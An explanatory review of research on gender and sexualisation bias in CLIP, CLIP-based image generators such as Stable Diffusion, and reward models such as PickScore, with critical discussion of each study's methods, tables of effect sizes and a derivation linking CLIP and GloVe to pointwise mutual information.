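CLIP's developers tested it for social bias in 2021, the year they released it. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP had learned many social biases because its image-text pairs were unfiltered and uncurated. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave the model photographs of Members of Congress and the labels that three commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same pictures. CLIP attached labels such as "blonde" and "brown hair" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were newscaster, television presenter, newsreader and judge. With 300 occupations as labels and a very low threshold for accepting one, CLIP attached "nanny" and "housekeeper" to women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" to men. On 10,000 photographs from FairFace,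 a public set of faces, it chose a crime-related label for 16.5 percent of the men and 9.8 percent of the women. None of the reported labels is sexual, so these tests could not show whether CLIP links women with pornography.

Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, who co-wrote the 2022 word-vector study, then joined colleagues to test CLIP for sexual objectification. Sexually objectifying someone means treating her as a body or a set of body parts, with less regard for her feelings and thoughts. In experiments, psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions to objectified individuals. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, adapted such experiments to nine models. These were eight versions of CLIP from OpenAI and OpenCLIP, an open counterpart trained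 on LAION-400M. The paper also includes an experiment with image generators, which is closer to what the 2022 warning predicted.

### Emotion words and clothing

The photographs for the emotion test come from a database made for research on objectification. They show ten white women from the waist up with neutral, angry, sad and happy faces, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. Each emotion has a strong and a weak version, and each woman wore her hair both tied back and loose. For strong anger, this gives 20 pictures of clothed women and 20 of the same women partly clothed.

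Wolfe and colleagues compared each picture of an angry woman with phrases such as "angry woman" and "angry person", and with the same phrases without "angry". They put six phrases of each kind into five formats, such as "a photo of a …", which made 30 prompts with "angry" and 30 without. The effect size *d* is positive if adding "angry" improves the match more for the clothed pictures than for the partly clothed ones.

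For strong anger, *d* was positive in all nine models and significant in seven, with significant values from 0.70 to 1.37. For strong sadness, it was significant in five models and reached 1.61. For strong happiness, it was significant in only three, and in one of those it was negative, meaning that the model associated "happy" more with the partly clothed pictures. Across all three emotions at both strengths, 27 of the 54 results were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. However, eight of the nine models were trained on OpenAI's data, so their results are not independent. According to the paper's text, six models had a large effect for both strong and weak anger, but its figures show five.

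The researchers offer two explanations for the weak results on happiness. People mostly post happy photographs online, so happiness may be CLIP's default for a face. Or, when the word "happy" appears with a picture of a woman in a bra, it may reflect the viewer's pleasure.

The experiment includes no men, so it shows an effect of clothing but can't show a difference between the sexes. CLIP might associate anger just as weakly with shirtless men. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no equivalent set of photographs of men exists. They also acknowledge that all ten women are white, and they expect a stronger effect for women of other ethnicities. That expectation is still untested, but the sexual captions that the 2021 audit found for "Latina" and "Desi" are a reason to test it.

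Even for these ten women, it isn't clear that CLIP fails to recognise the emotion. The test compares "angry woman" with plain "woman", not with "sad woman" or "happy woman". Captions for pictures of women in bras probably come largely from clothing shops and pornographic websites, where there is little reason to mention anger. CLIP could therefore have learned that the word "angry" seldom accompanies pictures of bras, whatever the woman's expression.

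The neutral photographs in the database could separate the two explanations. If "angry" also matched the clothed pictures better when the women had neutral faces, the clothes would be producing the effect without any failure to recognise anger. The paper reports no such test, but its results for weak expressions provide some evidence. If the effect depended on recognising the expression, it should shrink when the expression is weak. Averaged over the nine models, *d* falls from 0.93 to 0.75 for anger, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for sadness. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the clothes, although *d* is too indirect a measure to confirm it.

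### Saliency maps and captions

Wolfe and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to its match with a text. The texts were "a photo of a happy person" and the same phrase with "angry" or "sad" instead of "happy". The average maps highlighted only the face for the clothed women, but both the face and the chest for the partly clothed women. The researchers conclude that the body distracts CLIP from the emotional expression.

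The maps fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The prompt contains "photo" and "person" as well as the emotion word, and a bare chest may contribute to the match with "person". A second set of maps for "a photo of a person" would show whether the emotion word makes any difference.

The captioning test is better evidence of what happens in a working program, because effect sizes don't show how large a difference in cosine similarity is. Wolfe and colleagues used Antarctic Captions, an open-source program built on CLIP. It searches 50,000 words and two-word phrases for those closest to the picture and passes them to a language model, which writes captions that CLIP then ranks. They generated 1,000 captions for each photograph and counted the words that described the emotion the woman was meant to show, such as "scowling", "crying" or "smiling".

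For all three emotions, these words were at most about half as frequent when the woman was partly clothed, and the gap was widest for anger. Fewer than one in a thousand captions for angry women in bras contained a word for anger.

Oddly, words for happiness became rarer too, even though the captioning program used ViT-B32, a version of CLIP that had shown no significant effect of clothing on happiness in the association test. A caption has room for only a few details, and a bra is a more unusual detail than a smile, so the program may mention the bra instead of the emotion. People might do the same. Asking them to describe the same photographs would show whether the program leaves out the women's emotions more often than people do.

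The word count is also a loose measure of emotion. Eight of the twelve words on the anger list, including "frown", "serious" and "unhappy", are on the sadness list too, so the count can't show whether the program identified the right emotion. It does show that software built on CLIP described these women's feelings less often when they wore fewer clothes.

### Photographs of scientists, doctors and executives

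The profession test compares women with men. Wolfe and colleagues searched Google Images for "female scientist", "male scientist" and the equivalent phrases for doctors and CEOs, and took 20 pictures from each search. They left out pictures that were sexually suggestive, showed more than one person, or showed someone they recognised as famous. They compared each picture with six sexual phrases, such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", and with six terms for the profession, such as "executive" and "business leader".

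Here *d* is positive if CLIP associates the women's pictures more with the sexual phrases, and less with the profession, than the men's. The effect was significant in eight of the nine models for business (largest *d* 1.20), seven for medicine (1.11) and three for science (0.65). Science gave the weakest result, although the experiment was modelled on research showing that people associate female scientists with sex more than male scientists.

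The score combines a photograph's similarity to the sexual phrases with its similarity to the business terms, which would be better measured separately. Suppose a man's photograph has a cosine of 0.20 with the sexual phrases and 0.28 with the business terms, and a woman's has 0.20 and 0.25. Both match the sexual phrases equally well, but the woman's gets a more sexual score because it is less similar to business terms such as "executive". A positive *d* can therefore arise entirely from the stereotype that executives are men.

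There is some reason to suspect this, because Agarwal and colleagues had already found that CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to male politicians, and business and medicine are the two fields with strong results. But "scientist" is clearly male-associated in GloVe, so a stereotype about jobs might be expected to produce a strong result for science too. This is weak evidence, since GloVe and CLIP are different kinds of model. Publishing the average cosine with the sexual phrases separately for women and men would answer the question directly and needs no new data.

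The sexual phrases are a further weakness. Few people would caption a picture "person to have coitus with", so CLIP had little opportunity to learn which images match such a phrase. The explicit words in GloVe's female clusters are much more common on the web, and a test using them might find a stronger association with women or none at all. Wolfe and colleagues chose phrases that describe a person because the single words used in the psychological experiment, such as "sex" and "kiss", are unlike the descriptions CLIP compares with images. That choice is reasonable, but the phrases make their test a poor check on the word-vector finding.

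The samples are also small, with only 20 pictures per group. If a test gives a *d* of 0.80, another 20 women and 20 men from the same searches could plausibly give anything from about 0.2 to 1.2. The agreement between models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because all nine were tested on the same photographs. If the men in these pictures happen to look more like typical executives, all nine scores will be too high.

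### Differences between the nine models

The table gives the results for strong emotions and for the three professions. An asterisk marks a significant result. "ViT" stands for vision transformer and "RN" for ResNet, two kinds of image encoder.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
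| CLIP ViT-B16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| CLIP RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
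| OpenCLIP ViT-B32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

ViT-L14, the largest of the OpenAI transformers tested, has no significant effect for anger or sadness, and its effect for happiness is in the opposite direction. But it has the highest score of all nine models for medicine. RN50x4 also has weak results for emotion and strong ones for medicine and business. The two tests seem to measure at least two separate associations, one between clothing and emotion words and one between men and certain jobs. If both measured a single tendency to objectify women, a model that scored high on one should usually score high on the other.

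Size doesn't explain the exception, since RN50x64, the largest ResNet in the group, scores 1.06 for anger. The result for ViT-L14 has some practical importance because the image generator Stable Diffusion uses that model's text encoder. But the emotion test also involves the image encoder, so a weak result doesn't guarantee that a generator's pictures will show little bias.

OpenCLIP has the highest score for all three emotions. It is also the only model with a significant clothing effect in the expected direction for both strong and weak happiness. It has the same architecture as OpenAI's ViT-B32 but was trained on LAION-400M, the dataset in which auditors had found sexual captions. For the professions, the two models have similar results on science and business but different results on medicine. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show that the dataset caused the differences.

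### Tests with broader word lists

Later researchers have tested CLIP with many more words, though few of the words were sexual. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words on topics such as appearance, behaviour, crime and occupation. They took words from earlier studies and added suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5, after discarding about 60 percent of its suggestions. They put each word into a caption such as "a photo of a bossy person" and compared the caption with FairFace photographs.

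They measured the association in two ways. The first was a version of the single-category effect size, comparing women's faces with men's. The second was to retrieve the 100 photographs closest to each caption and count who was in them, which is more like what someone using a search engine would see. FairFace has roughly equal numbers of women and men from seven ethnic groups, so an unbiased search should return a similar mixture.

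Hamidieh and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a larger OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a version trained on faces, and a version that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. The larger OpenCLIP model showed the most gender bias and the least racial bias. These were its strongest associations in six of the categories:

| Category | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | handsome (1.19) | pretty (0.68) |
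| Behaviour | ambitious (0.53) | bossy (0.60) |
| Education and employment | rich (0.62) | underrepresented (0.21) |
| Crime | terrorist (0.75) | abnormal (0.02) |
| Portrayal in the media | barbaric (0.43) | sassy (0.71) |
| Occupation | delivery man (0.95) | princess (1.09) |

Only three words on the list are plainly sexual: "sexy" (in the appearance category), "promiscuous" (behaviour) and "hypersexual" (media). None had the highest score for women in its category, where the top words were "pretty", "bossy" and "sassy" respectively. The sexual words could still have considerable scores for women, such as 0.60 or 0.70. The result is weak evidence against a dominant sexual association, at least with faces.

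So-B-IT uses photographs of faces, so any association with "sexy" has to come from the face, hair or make-up, not from a bra or a pose. But if CLIP has learned to link sexual words with women's bodies and not their faces, So-B-IT would miss it. This gap is serious because the pornographic captions in web data mostly accompany pictures of bodies.

So-B-IT shows why tests should look at groups of women separately. More than half of the photographs that the OpenCLIP model retrieved for "homemaker" were of Indian women, who make up about one in fourteen people in a balanced set. Searches for "maid" also returned women of colour more often. A test of all women together would have found that both jobs were associated with women but missed the ethnic pattern. Testing "sexy" and "hypersexual" in the same way would help check the audits' findings about "Asian" and "Latina".

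The largest collection of association tests does not cover sexual content. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models. The gender tests measured whether women or men lie closer to pleasant words and pictures. In two versions, models that were better at recognising images tended to associate men more with pleasantness (correlations of −0.51 and −0.27). As with word vectors, pleasantness is a poor measure of sexualisation.

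Ghate and colleagues also found that results depend on the items in the test. They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant items from earlier studies with ones that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of the effect sizes fell by 34 percent in text-only tests, but by only 5 percent overall. The established word lists had added noise, and the sexual phrases in the profession test have been used and checked much less than those lists.

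### Objects and backgrounds in the photographs

Photographs of women and men differ in their objects and backgrounds as well as in the people they show. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of photographs that researchers commonly use to measure gender bias. They trained programs to predict whether a picture showed a woman or a man. Given only a list of the objects in the picture, the programs were right 71 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Given only the background, with a black box over the person, they were right 58 to 66 percent of the time.

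A model could therefore appear to favour men for "doctor" because the men in the photographs stand near medical equipment more often. To find out how much such details matter, Hirota and colleagues covered 10 to 30 percent of the objects or blurred the background, then measured the bias again. They checked that people could still tell women from men in the altered photographs. For CLIP models, they measured bias by retrieving the 1,000 photographs closest to a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" and comparing the shares of women and men.

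The measured bias changed by these amounts, across the four collections and different strengths of alteration:

| Model | Objects covered | Background blurred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12–25% | 5–51% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9–22% | 6–24% |
| SigLIP | 3–12% | 9–28% |

SigLIP is a newer Google model of the same general type. Objects affected it less than they affected the two CLIP models, but backgrounds still mattered. When the researchers slightly blurred the backgrounds and searched again for "a photo of an unkind person", only one of SigLIP's top ten pictures stayed the same. All the prompts were adjectives or occupations with no sexual meaning, so the experiment doesn't show whether SigLIP sexualises women more or less than CLIP does.

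The figures reported by Hirota and colleagues support a milder conclusion than their claim that current benchmarks reflect incidental features "rather than actual gender bias". If 60 percent of the photographs retrieved for a prompt showed men, a change of 51 percent in their measure would move that share to about 55 or 66 percent. Most of the changes for CLIP models were less than half that size. The figures also don't distinguish increases from decreases, so incidental features may sometimes hide bias instead of creating it. However, blurring leaves much of a background recognisable and most objects stayed visible, so the surroundings could have more influence than the table suggests.

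This influence can make a result wrong for some purposes but not others. If a search for "executive" returns mostly men, the user sees the same page whether CLIP responded to the men's faces or to their desks. But the cause matters for the claim that CLIP has learned something about women themselves, as in the profession test.

Of the results on objectification, that test's is the most open to doubt, because the 120 photographs came straight from a web search and nobody matched the women's and men's pictures for clothing, equipment or setting. If more of the male doctors had a stethoscope or stood in an operating theatre, their pictures would lie closer to "surgeon", and the women's would seem to lean towards sex by comparison. Setting could also explain the weak result for science. The pictures of scientists showed both sexes in laboratories, which might indicate the profession clearly enough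 to reduce any difference between women and men.

The emotion test controls much better for other differences between the pictures. It compares the same ten women in standardised photographs, so differences in setting can't explain why CLIP matches the emotion words more closely to the clothed pictures. So-B-IT falls between the two tests, since its close-up faces leave little room for objects but still differ in make-up, hair and expression. The politicians in the developers' photographs share an occupation, which removes one difference, but their clothes still differ. With a lower threshold for accepting labels, CLIP labelled many of the men "suit" and "tie".

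Hirota and colleagues also found that altering the pictures can change which model appears least biased. This is a reason not to read much into the ranking of the nine models in the profession test, including ViT-L14's first place for medicine. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of incidental features, and warn that using an image generator to make matched pictures may introduce other biases. They recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when the pictures are altered. Wolfe and colleagues published links to their photographs of professionals, so other researchers could take the pictures that are still online, blur the backgrounds or crop to the faces, and run the test again.

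## Sexualised images of women from text-to-image systems

Text-to-image systems produce pictures, while association tests only compare vectors, so these systems allow a more direct check of the 2022 warning that innocent words for women and girls could lead to sexual images. Early systems used CLIP in two ways, which affects how much of their output we can attribute to CLIP.

### Two ways of using CLIP in an image generator

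VQGAN-CLIP, an open-source system, combines CLIP with VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. The program starts with arbitrary codes, draws the picture and uses CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the picture and the prompt. It then changes the codes slightly to raise the similarity, and repeats the process many times. VQGAN limits which pictures are possible but receives no text, so the prompt affects the picture only through CLIP's score.

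Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, but not its image encoder, to generate pictures. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A separate image network, trained on captioned pictures, starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those vectors. Version 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, which the developers left unchanged while training the image network.

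A sexual association can enter Stable Diffusion through the text encoder, which may give an innocent word a vector close to those of sexual words, or through the image network, which may have learned from sexual pictures whose captions contained that word. In VQGAN-CLIP, the prompt can influence the picture only through CLIP.

### Results for girls and boys

Wolfe and colleagues tested both systems in the same paper as their experiments on emotions and professions. They left out DALL-E and GLIDE, two other generators that use CLIP, because OpenAI had added unknown measures against bias to DALL-E and had filtered GLIDE's training data so that it would not draw people.

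Researchers gave VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion seven neutral prompts naming girls and seven matching ones naming boys, and generated 100 images from each prompt with each system. An NSFW classifier then sorted the images into five categories, three of which the researchers counted as sexualised. The share of sexualised images for girls reached 73 percent in VQGAN-CLIP and 42 percent in Stable Diffusion, while for boys it never exceeded 9 percent.

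These are the highest of seven rates, so they overstate what a typical prompt produced. With 100 images per prompt, chance could also move a rate of 42 percent by about ten percentage points in either direction. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the difference between girls and boys.

Most of the prompts concerned minors, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not look at those images or release any code that could produce such material. People therefore checked the classifier's judgement only on the 200 VQGAN-CLIP images from the two prompts about adults.

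### Whether the NSFW classifier exaggerates the difference

The check matters because NSFW classifiers may be biased themselves. In 2023, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann reported in *The Guardian* on an investigation that found AI algorithms objectify women's bodies. If a classifier flags pictures of women more readily than comparable pictures of men, its results will show a difference between the sexes even where none exists.

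Two researchers independently labelled the 200 images as sexualised or not before they saw the classifier's results:

| Who or what judged the images | Women, sexualised | Men, sexualised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 75% | 9% | 8 to 1 |
| Second rater | 88% | 12% | 7 to 1 |
| Classifier | 47% | 3% | 16 to 1 |

The classifier flagged more than half as many images of women as the raters did, but only a quarter to a third as many images of men. It therefore seems to have detected sexualised women about twice as readily as sexualised men, as the objection predicts. The paper presents the lower counts for both sexes as a sign that its results are cautious, which is true of the absolute rates but may not be true of the difference between women and men.

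This estimate is rough because it depends on just three flagged images of men, but it suggests that the 9 percent ceiling for boys may be too low. The raters' figures still show a very large difference, so the classifier's bias can't account for the result in VQGAN-CLIP.

The paper also reports good agreement between the two raters and the classifier, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (1 would mean perfect consistency). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample combines two groups with such different rates. Judges can score well by agreeing that one group is more sexualised, even if they often disagree about individual pictures. The raters could also see whether a picture showed a woman or a man, and they may share some of the classifier's bias.

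Nobody checked the Stable Diffusion images in this way. If the classifier is twice as sensitive to sexualised women there too, the highest rate for girls would still be more than twice the highest rate for boys after correction. Stable Diffusion therefore probably does produce sexualised images of girls more often than of boys, but the size of the difference is less certain.

### The complaints about Lensa

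Ordinary users made similar complaints in 2022, when the photo-editing app Lensa became popular for its AI portraits. Melissa Heikkilä wrote about her own portraits in *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent*. Wolfe and colleagues list Lensa among the applications built on CLIP and describe public outrage that the app sexualised pictures of girls and women but not of men.

The complaints show that the problem reached a consumer product and affected people who had not asked for sexual images. They don't indicate how common it was, because users with unremarkable portraits had little reason to write about them. Lensa also worked from users' photographs, so its results are not directly comparable with images generated from a text prompt.

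### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, January 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the later Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which allows a test of whether the difference persisted as developers changed their data and methods. The researchers asked each version for front-facing photographs of Asian, Black and White women and men, described with one of ten adjectives, such as "happy", "unhappy" or "intelligent", or with none. Each version generated 200 images for each of the 66 combinations, giving 26,400 images in total.

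In both the older and newer versions, the classifier flagged images of women as NSFW more often than images of men. The researchers also looked through the images and found that women had more exposed skin than men, whatever the adjective.

Doh and colleagues used the same NSFW classifier as the earlier experiment, without having people check its results. They acknowledge that such classifiers may flag women more readily. If the rough factor of two from the VQGAN-CLIP images applies here, the classifier alone could produce a difference of up to two to one. The researchers' own inspection supports the finding, but they did not measure exposed skin or have independent raters assess it.

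In the same study, the researchers ran three gender classifiers on the generated faces. Among faces that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from prompts without an adjective, one classifier, DeepFace, correctly classified all the men but only 76.5 percent of the women. When the prompt described the woman as "unhappy", it classified only 9.7 percent correctly. Gender classifiers do a different job from NSFW classifiers, but these results are a reason not to assume that an unchecked classifier is equally accurate for both sexes.

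Stable Diffusion 3.5 also made women more conventionally attractive by default than version 2.1 did. When the researchers compared faces by their CLIP vectors, women's faces generated by version 3.5 from prompts without an adjective were more similar to "attractive" faces than to "unattractive" ones, while men's were more similar to "unattractive" ones. In version 2.1, faces from such prompts leaned towards "unattractive". CLIP's own biases could affect this measurement, but comparisons using ArcFace, a face-recognition network, also showed a much stronger shift towards attractiveness for women than for men in version 3.5. This finding concerns a tendency to judge women by their looks, which is milder than sexualising them.

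### What human raters found in 2025

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, November 2025) asked people to assess the images, which avoided the problem of biased classifiers. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which Freepik trained only on images labelled safe for work. The prompts described a man, a woman or a non-binary person with a positive, neutral or negative trait, which gave nine conditions. For half of the images, a language model first expanded the prompt into a longer description.

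The researchers generated 5,984 images and selected 1,200 for rating, balanced by gender and by type of trait. They recruited 60 women and non-binary people in the United Kingdom who regularly used visual social media. Three of them rated each image from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). About 56 percent of the ratings were 1, and 22 percent were 4 or higher. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

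According to the paper, images of women from neutral prompts received lower ratings than images from most other conditions. The largest gap was with images of men from positive prompts, which scored 0.62 points higher. Images of women from negative prompts scored 0.47 points higher than those from neutral prompts. This seems to be the opposite of the 2022 result.

The direction of these differences is uncertain, however, because the paper reports the differences between conditions but not the average rating for each. The statistics package that Dinkar and colleagues used normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but their text interprets the differences the other way round. If they printed the package's usual output, images of women from neutral prompts were rated the most sexual, not the least. Publishing the nine averages would settle this.

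Regardless of the direction, images of women and of men from neutral prompts differed by only 0.045 points on the six-point scale, far too little to distinguish from chance. This is the closest match to the earlier experiment, which compared girls with boys. The raters found no sign of the large difference between the sexes that appeared in VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

This limits how widely the earlier result applies but doesn't overturn it. The two studies used different generators, and developers had filtered the data for the newer ones more heavily. The earlier prompts mostly named minors without further description, while the 2025 prompts named adults and mentioned a feature such as the shape of the lips or nose, which may make the images focus on the face. We can conclude only that a large difference between women and men doesn't occur with every generator or every neutral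 prompt.

The conflict with the 2026 comparison is harder to explain, because both studies included a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The classifier's bias could explain it, or so could differences in the versions or prompts. One study used the Medium version and named each person's race, while the other used the Large version and asked for full-length photographs. People could rate a sample of the 26,400 images from the 2026 comparison to determine which explanation is right.

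### Reward models

The studies so far examined the images that generators produce from users' prompts. Developers also use reward models, which score images for quality or for how well they match a prompt. They use these scores to select training images, tune generators, choose the best of several pictures and compare systems. A reward model that gives higher scores to sexualised pictures of women could influence all of these steps.

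Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this in April 2026. They examined six reward models, four of which are built directly on CLIP:

| Reward model | What the score represents | Built on CLIP | Used to optimise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | How well the image matches the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | How attractive the image is, whatever the prompt | Yes | Yes |
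| PickScore | Which image users of a web app would choose | Yes | Yes |
| HPS | How annotators would rank the image | Yes | Yes |
| ImageReward | How annotators would rate and rank the image | No | Yes |
| VQAScore | How likely a model is to answer that the image shows what the prompt describes | Partly: its standard version uses CLIP's image encoder | No |

The optimisation experiment used the first five. For the same prompt, a generator draws a different picture from different starting noise. The researchers looked for the noise that would give the highest score:

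$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *ε* the noise, *G* the generator and *R* the reward model. The program generates a picture, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the picture's score, makes that change and generates the picture again. It does this 100 times. The generator stays the same, so a consistent change in the pictures shows what the reward model scores highly.

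The prompts asked for full-body photographs of women and men in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bicycle, and many also named the person's race. The researchers used three generators that produce a picture in one step: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. They measured sexualisation before and after the optimisation.

Optimising for PickScore had the strongest effect, raising the share of images flagged as NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase for any combination of reward model and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also raised the rate more for women than for men, but the paper reports this for only one generator, SD-Turbo.

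Abdel Magid and colleagues took two precautions against classifier bias. First, they measured the change in each image's label instead of comparing the final rates. This removes any difference present at the start, but a classifier that flags women at a lower level of exposed skin than men could still newly flag more women than men after the same change in clothing.

The second, stronger precaution used a separate program to divide each person in the pictures into skin, clothing and hair, and to calculate how much of the visible person was bare skin below the face. This measure has no category for sexual content, so it can't be biased in the same way as an NSFW classifier. With PickScore, bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, close to the ratio of 2.7 for the NSFW rate. Because the two measures agree, the classifier is unlikely to have produced the difference.

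Using CLIP as a starting point doesn't explain why PickScore stands out. HPS is also a version of CLIP trained on people's preferences, yet the paper doesn't single out HPS or CLIP itself for sexualising women. ImageReward, which isn't built on CLIP, showed a difference with one generator.

The people whose choices trained PickScore are a more likely source. They were anonymous visitors to a web app who typed their own prompts and chose the picture they preferred. If many of them wanted sexual pictures of women, PickScore would have learned to reward those pictures even when the prompt didn't ask for them. Earlier research that Abdel Magid and colleagues cite found child sexual abuse material in PickScore's training data, so its makers had not kept out illegal content. For HPS, by contrast, a language model had edited the prompts to reduce bias, and hired annotators ranked the pictures. Retraining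 PickScore without the sexual prompts would test this explanation.

Other reward models distorted pictures in different ways. In a second experiment, the researchers started with noise that produced a person of a known gender and race, and used prompts that named only an occupation. Optimising for CLIP's score made more than 26 percent of the women appear male, and optimising for ImageReward did so for more than 39 percent. HPS made 89 percent of the people who were not White appear White. The researchers used CLIP vectors to judge gender and race, so some of these changes may be CLIP's errors. A tendency to replace women with men is different from a tendency to sexualise them, and a single score for "gender bias" would not distinguish between them.

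The experiment shows which pictures get higher scores, but not how much the scores have changed any published generator. Developers who tune a generator with a reward model adjust the generator's internal settings, usually over many prompts, and may combine several scores or add a safety filter. Searching for the best noise for one picture can also produce extreme pictures that ordinary tuning would not. We expect tuning with PickScore to shift pictures in the same direction, but Abdel Magid and colleagues left that test to later work.

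### The text encoder and the image training data

VQGAN-CLIP gives the clearest evidence about CLIP. Its image network, VQGAN, learned from ImageNet without captions, and the researchers used the same network for prompts about girls and prompts about boys. Only CLIP's score differed, so CLIP must be the source of the difference in output. ImageNet limits what VQGAN can draw, and earlier auditors had found pornographic pictures in that dataset, but this can't explain why the program moved towards sexual pictures for only one set of prompts.

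CLIP's image encoder also contributes to the score, though, so this result doesn't isolate the text encoder. The text encoder may place words for girls near sexual words, or the image encoder may place sexual pictures near pictures of girls in general.

The image network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 could also have learned the association from its own training data, which was part of LAION-5B. Doh and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Bloomberg that 20 percent of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms. An image network trained on such pairs could learn to produce sexual pictures for "Latina" even if the text encoder had no sexual association with the word. The rates for girls also followed different patterns across prompts in Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP. This suggests that the two systems didn't simply inherit one association from CLIP, although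 the difference may also reflect the different versions of CLIP they used.

Comparing later versions of Stable Diffusion doesn't separate the effects of the text encoder from those of the image data, because the developers changed both. Version 2.1 has a text encoder from OpenCLIP, and version 3.5 combines two CLIP-type encoders with T5, a language model trained only on text. The developers trained version 2.1 on filtered parts of LAION-5B. They have not disclosed the data for version 3.5, but its documentation describes NSFW filters, the removal of near-duplicates, a ranking of images by attractiveness and captions written by another AI model.

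Machine-written captions should contain far fewer of the sexual search terms that websites attach to ordinary photographs, so if the difference between women and men in version 3.5 is real, false captions are unlikely to be its only cause. The pictures themselves may show women with less clothing than men, as advertising and fashion photographs often do, and an accurate caption would not correct that.

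F-Lite provides a limited test of how training images affect sexualised output. Its developers trained it on about 80 million images labelled safe for work, yet Dinkar and colleagues found no significant difference between its sexual-content ratings and those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Filtering out explicit images may therefore not be enough to prevent such output. But the researchers point out that nobody outside the company knows how accurate the labels were, and the two models differ in many other ways.

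CLIP influenced Stable Diffusion through its training images as well as through the text encoder that processes prompts. LAION used CLIP to filter the images that the image network learned from. Ranking images with LAION's aesthetic predictor would add to CLIP's influence, because the predictor computes its scores from CLIP's image vectors. Removing CLIP's text encoder from a generator would not remove these effects on the training data.

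A controlled experiment would train the same image network four times, with either CLIP's text encoder or one trained only on text, and with or without the sexual images and captions. If changing the encoder but not the training images reduced the difference in sexualisation between women and men, the encoder would be contributing to it. If changing the training images had the larger effect, filtering or balancing the data would be the more promising remedy. None of these four studies ran this experiment.

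## How much of a model's bias can be traced to its training data

GloVe and CLIP share no vectors and probably learned from different web pages. Both could still have learned to link women with sexual content, because their training procedures fit vectors to nearly the same statistic: how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Their training data is therefore the obvious place to look for the bias's source. Several groups have tried to measure how much of a model's bias its training data accounts for, though mostly for biases other than sexualisation.

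### The statistic behind both models

GloVe's training brings the dot product of two words, plus their two *b* terms, close to the logarithm of their tally. If the *b* terms correct completely for how common each word is, the dot product equals the pointwise mutual information of the pair, plus a constant *c*:

$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j \approx \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} + c$$

*P(i,j)* is the pair's share of all the tallies in the table, and *P(i)* and *P(j)* are the shares of the two words. Training doesn't force the *b* terms to take exactly these values, so the formula describes an ideal case.

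CLIP reaches a similar formula by matching images with captions. For each image *v* in a batch, one caption is the true one and the others are effectively random draws from the collection. A caption *t* is more likely to be the true one if it often accompanies such images, and less likely if it is common everywhere. By Bayes' rule, its probability of being the true caption is proportional to *P(t|v)/P(t)*. CLIP's own prediction is proportional to *e* raised to the scaled cosine. The two agree when the scaled cosine equals the logarithm of the ratio, plus some amount that is the same for every caption compared with that image. The same reasoning applies when CLIP chooses an image for a caption. Both conditions can hold together only if the added amount is the same for all pairs:

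$$\alpha \cos(v,t) = \log \frac{P(v,t)}{P(v)\,P(t)} + c$$

Here *α* is CLIP's scale factor.

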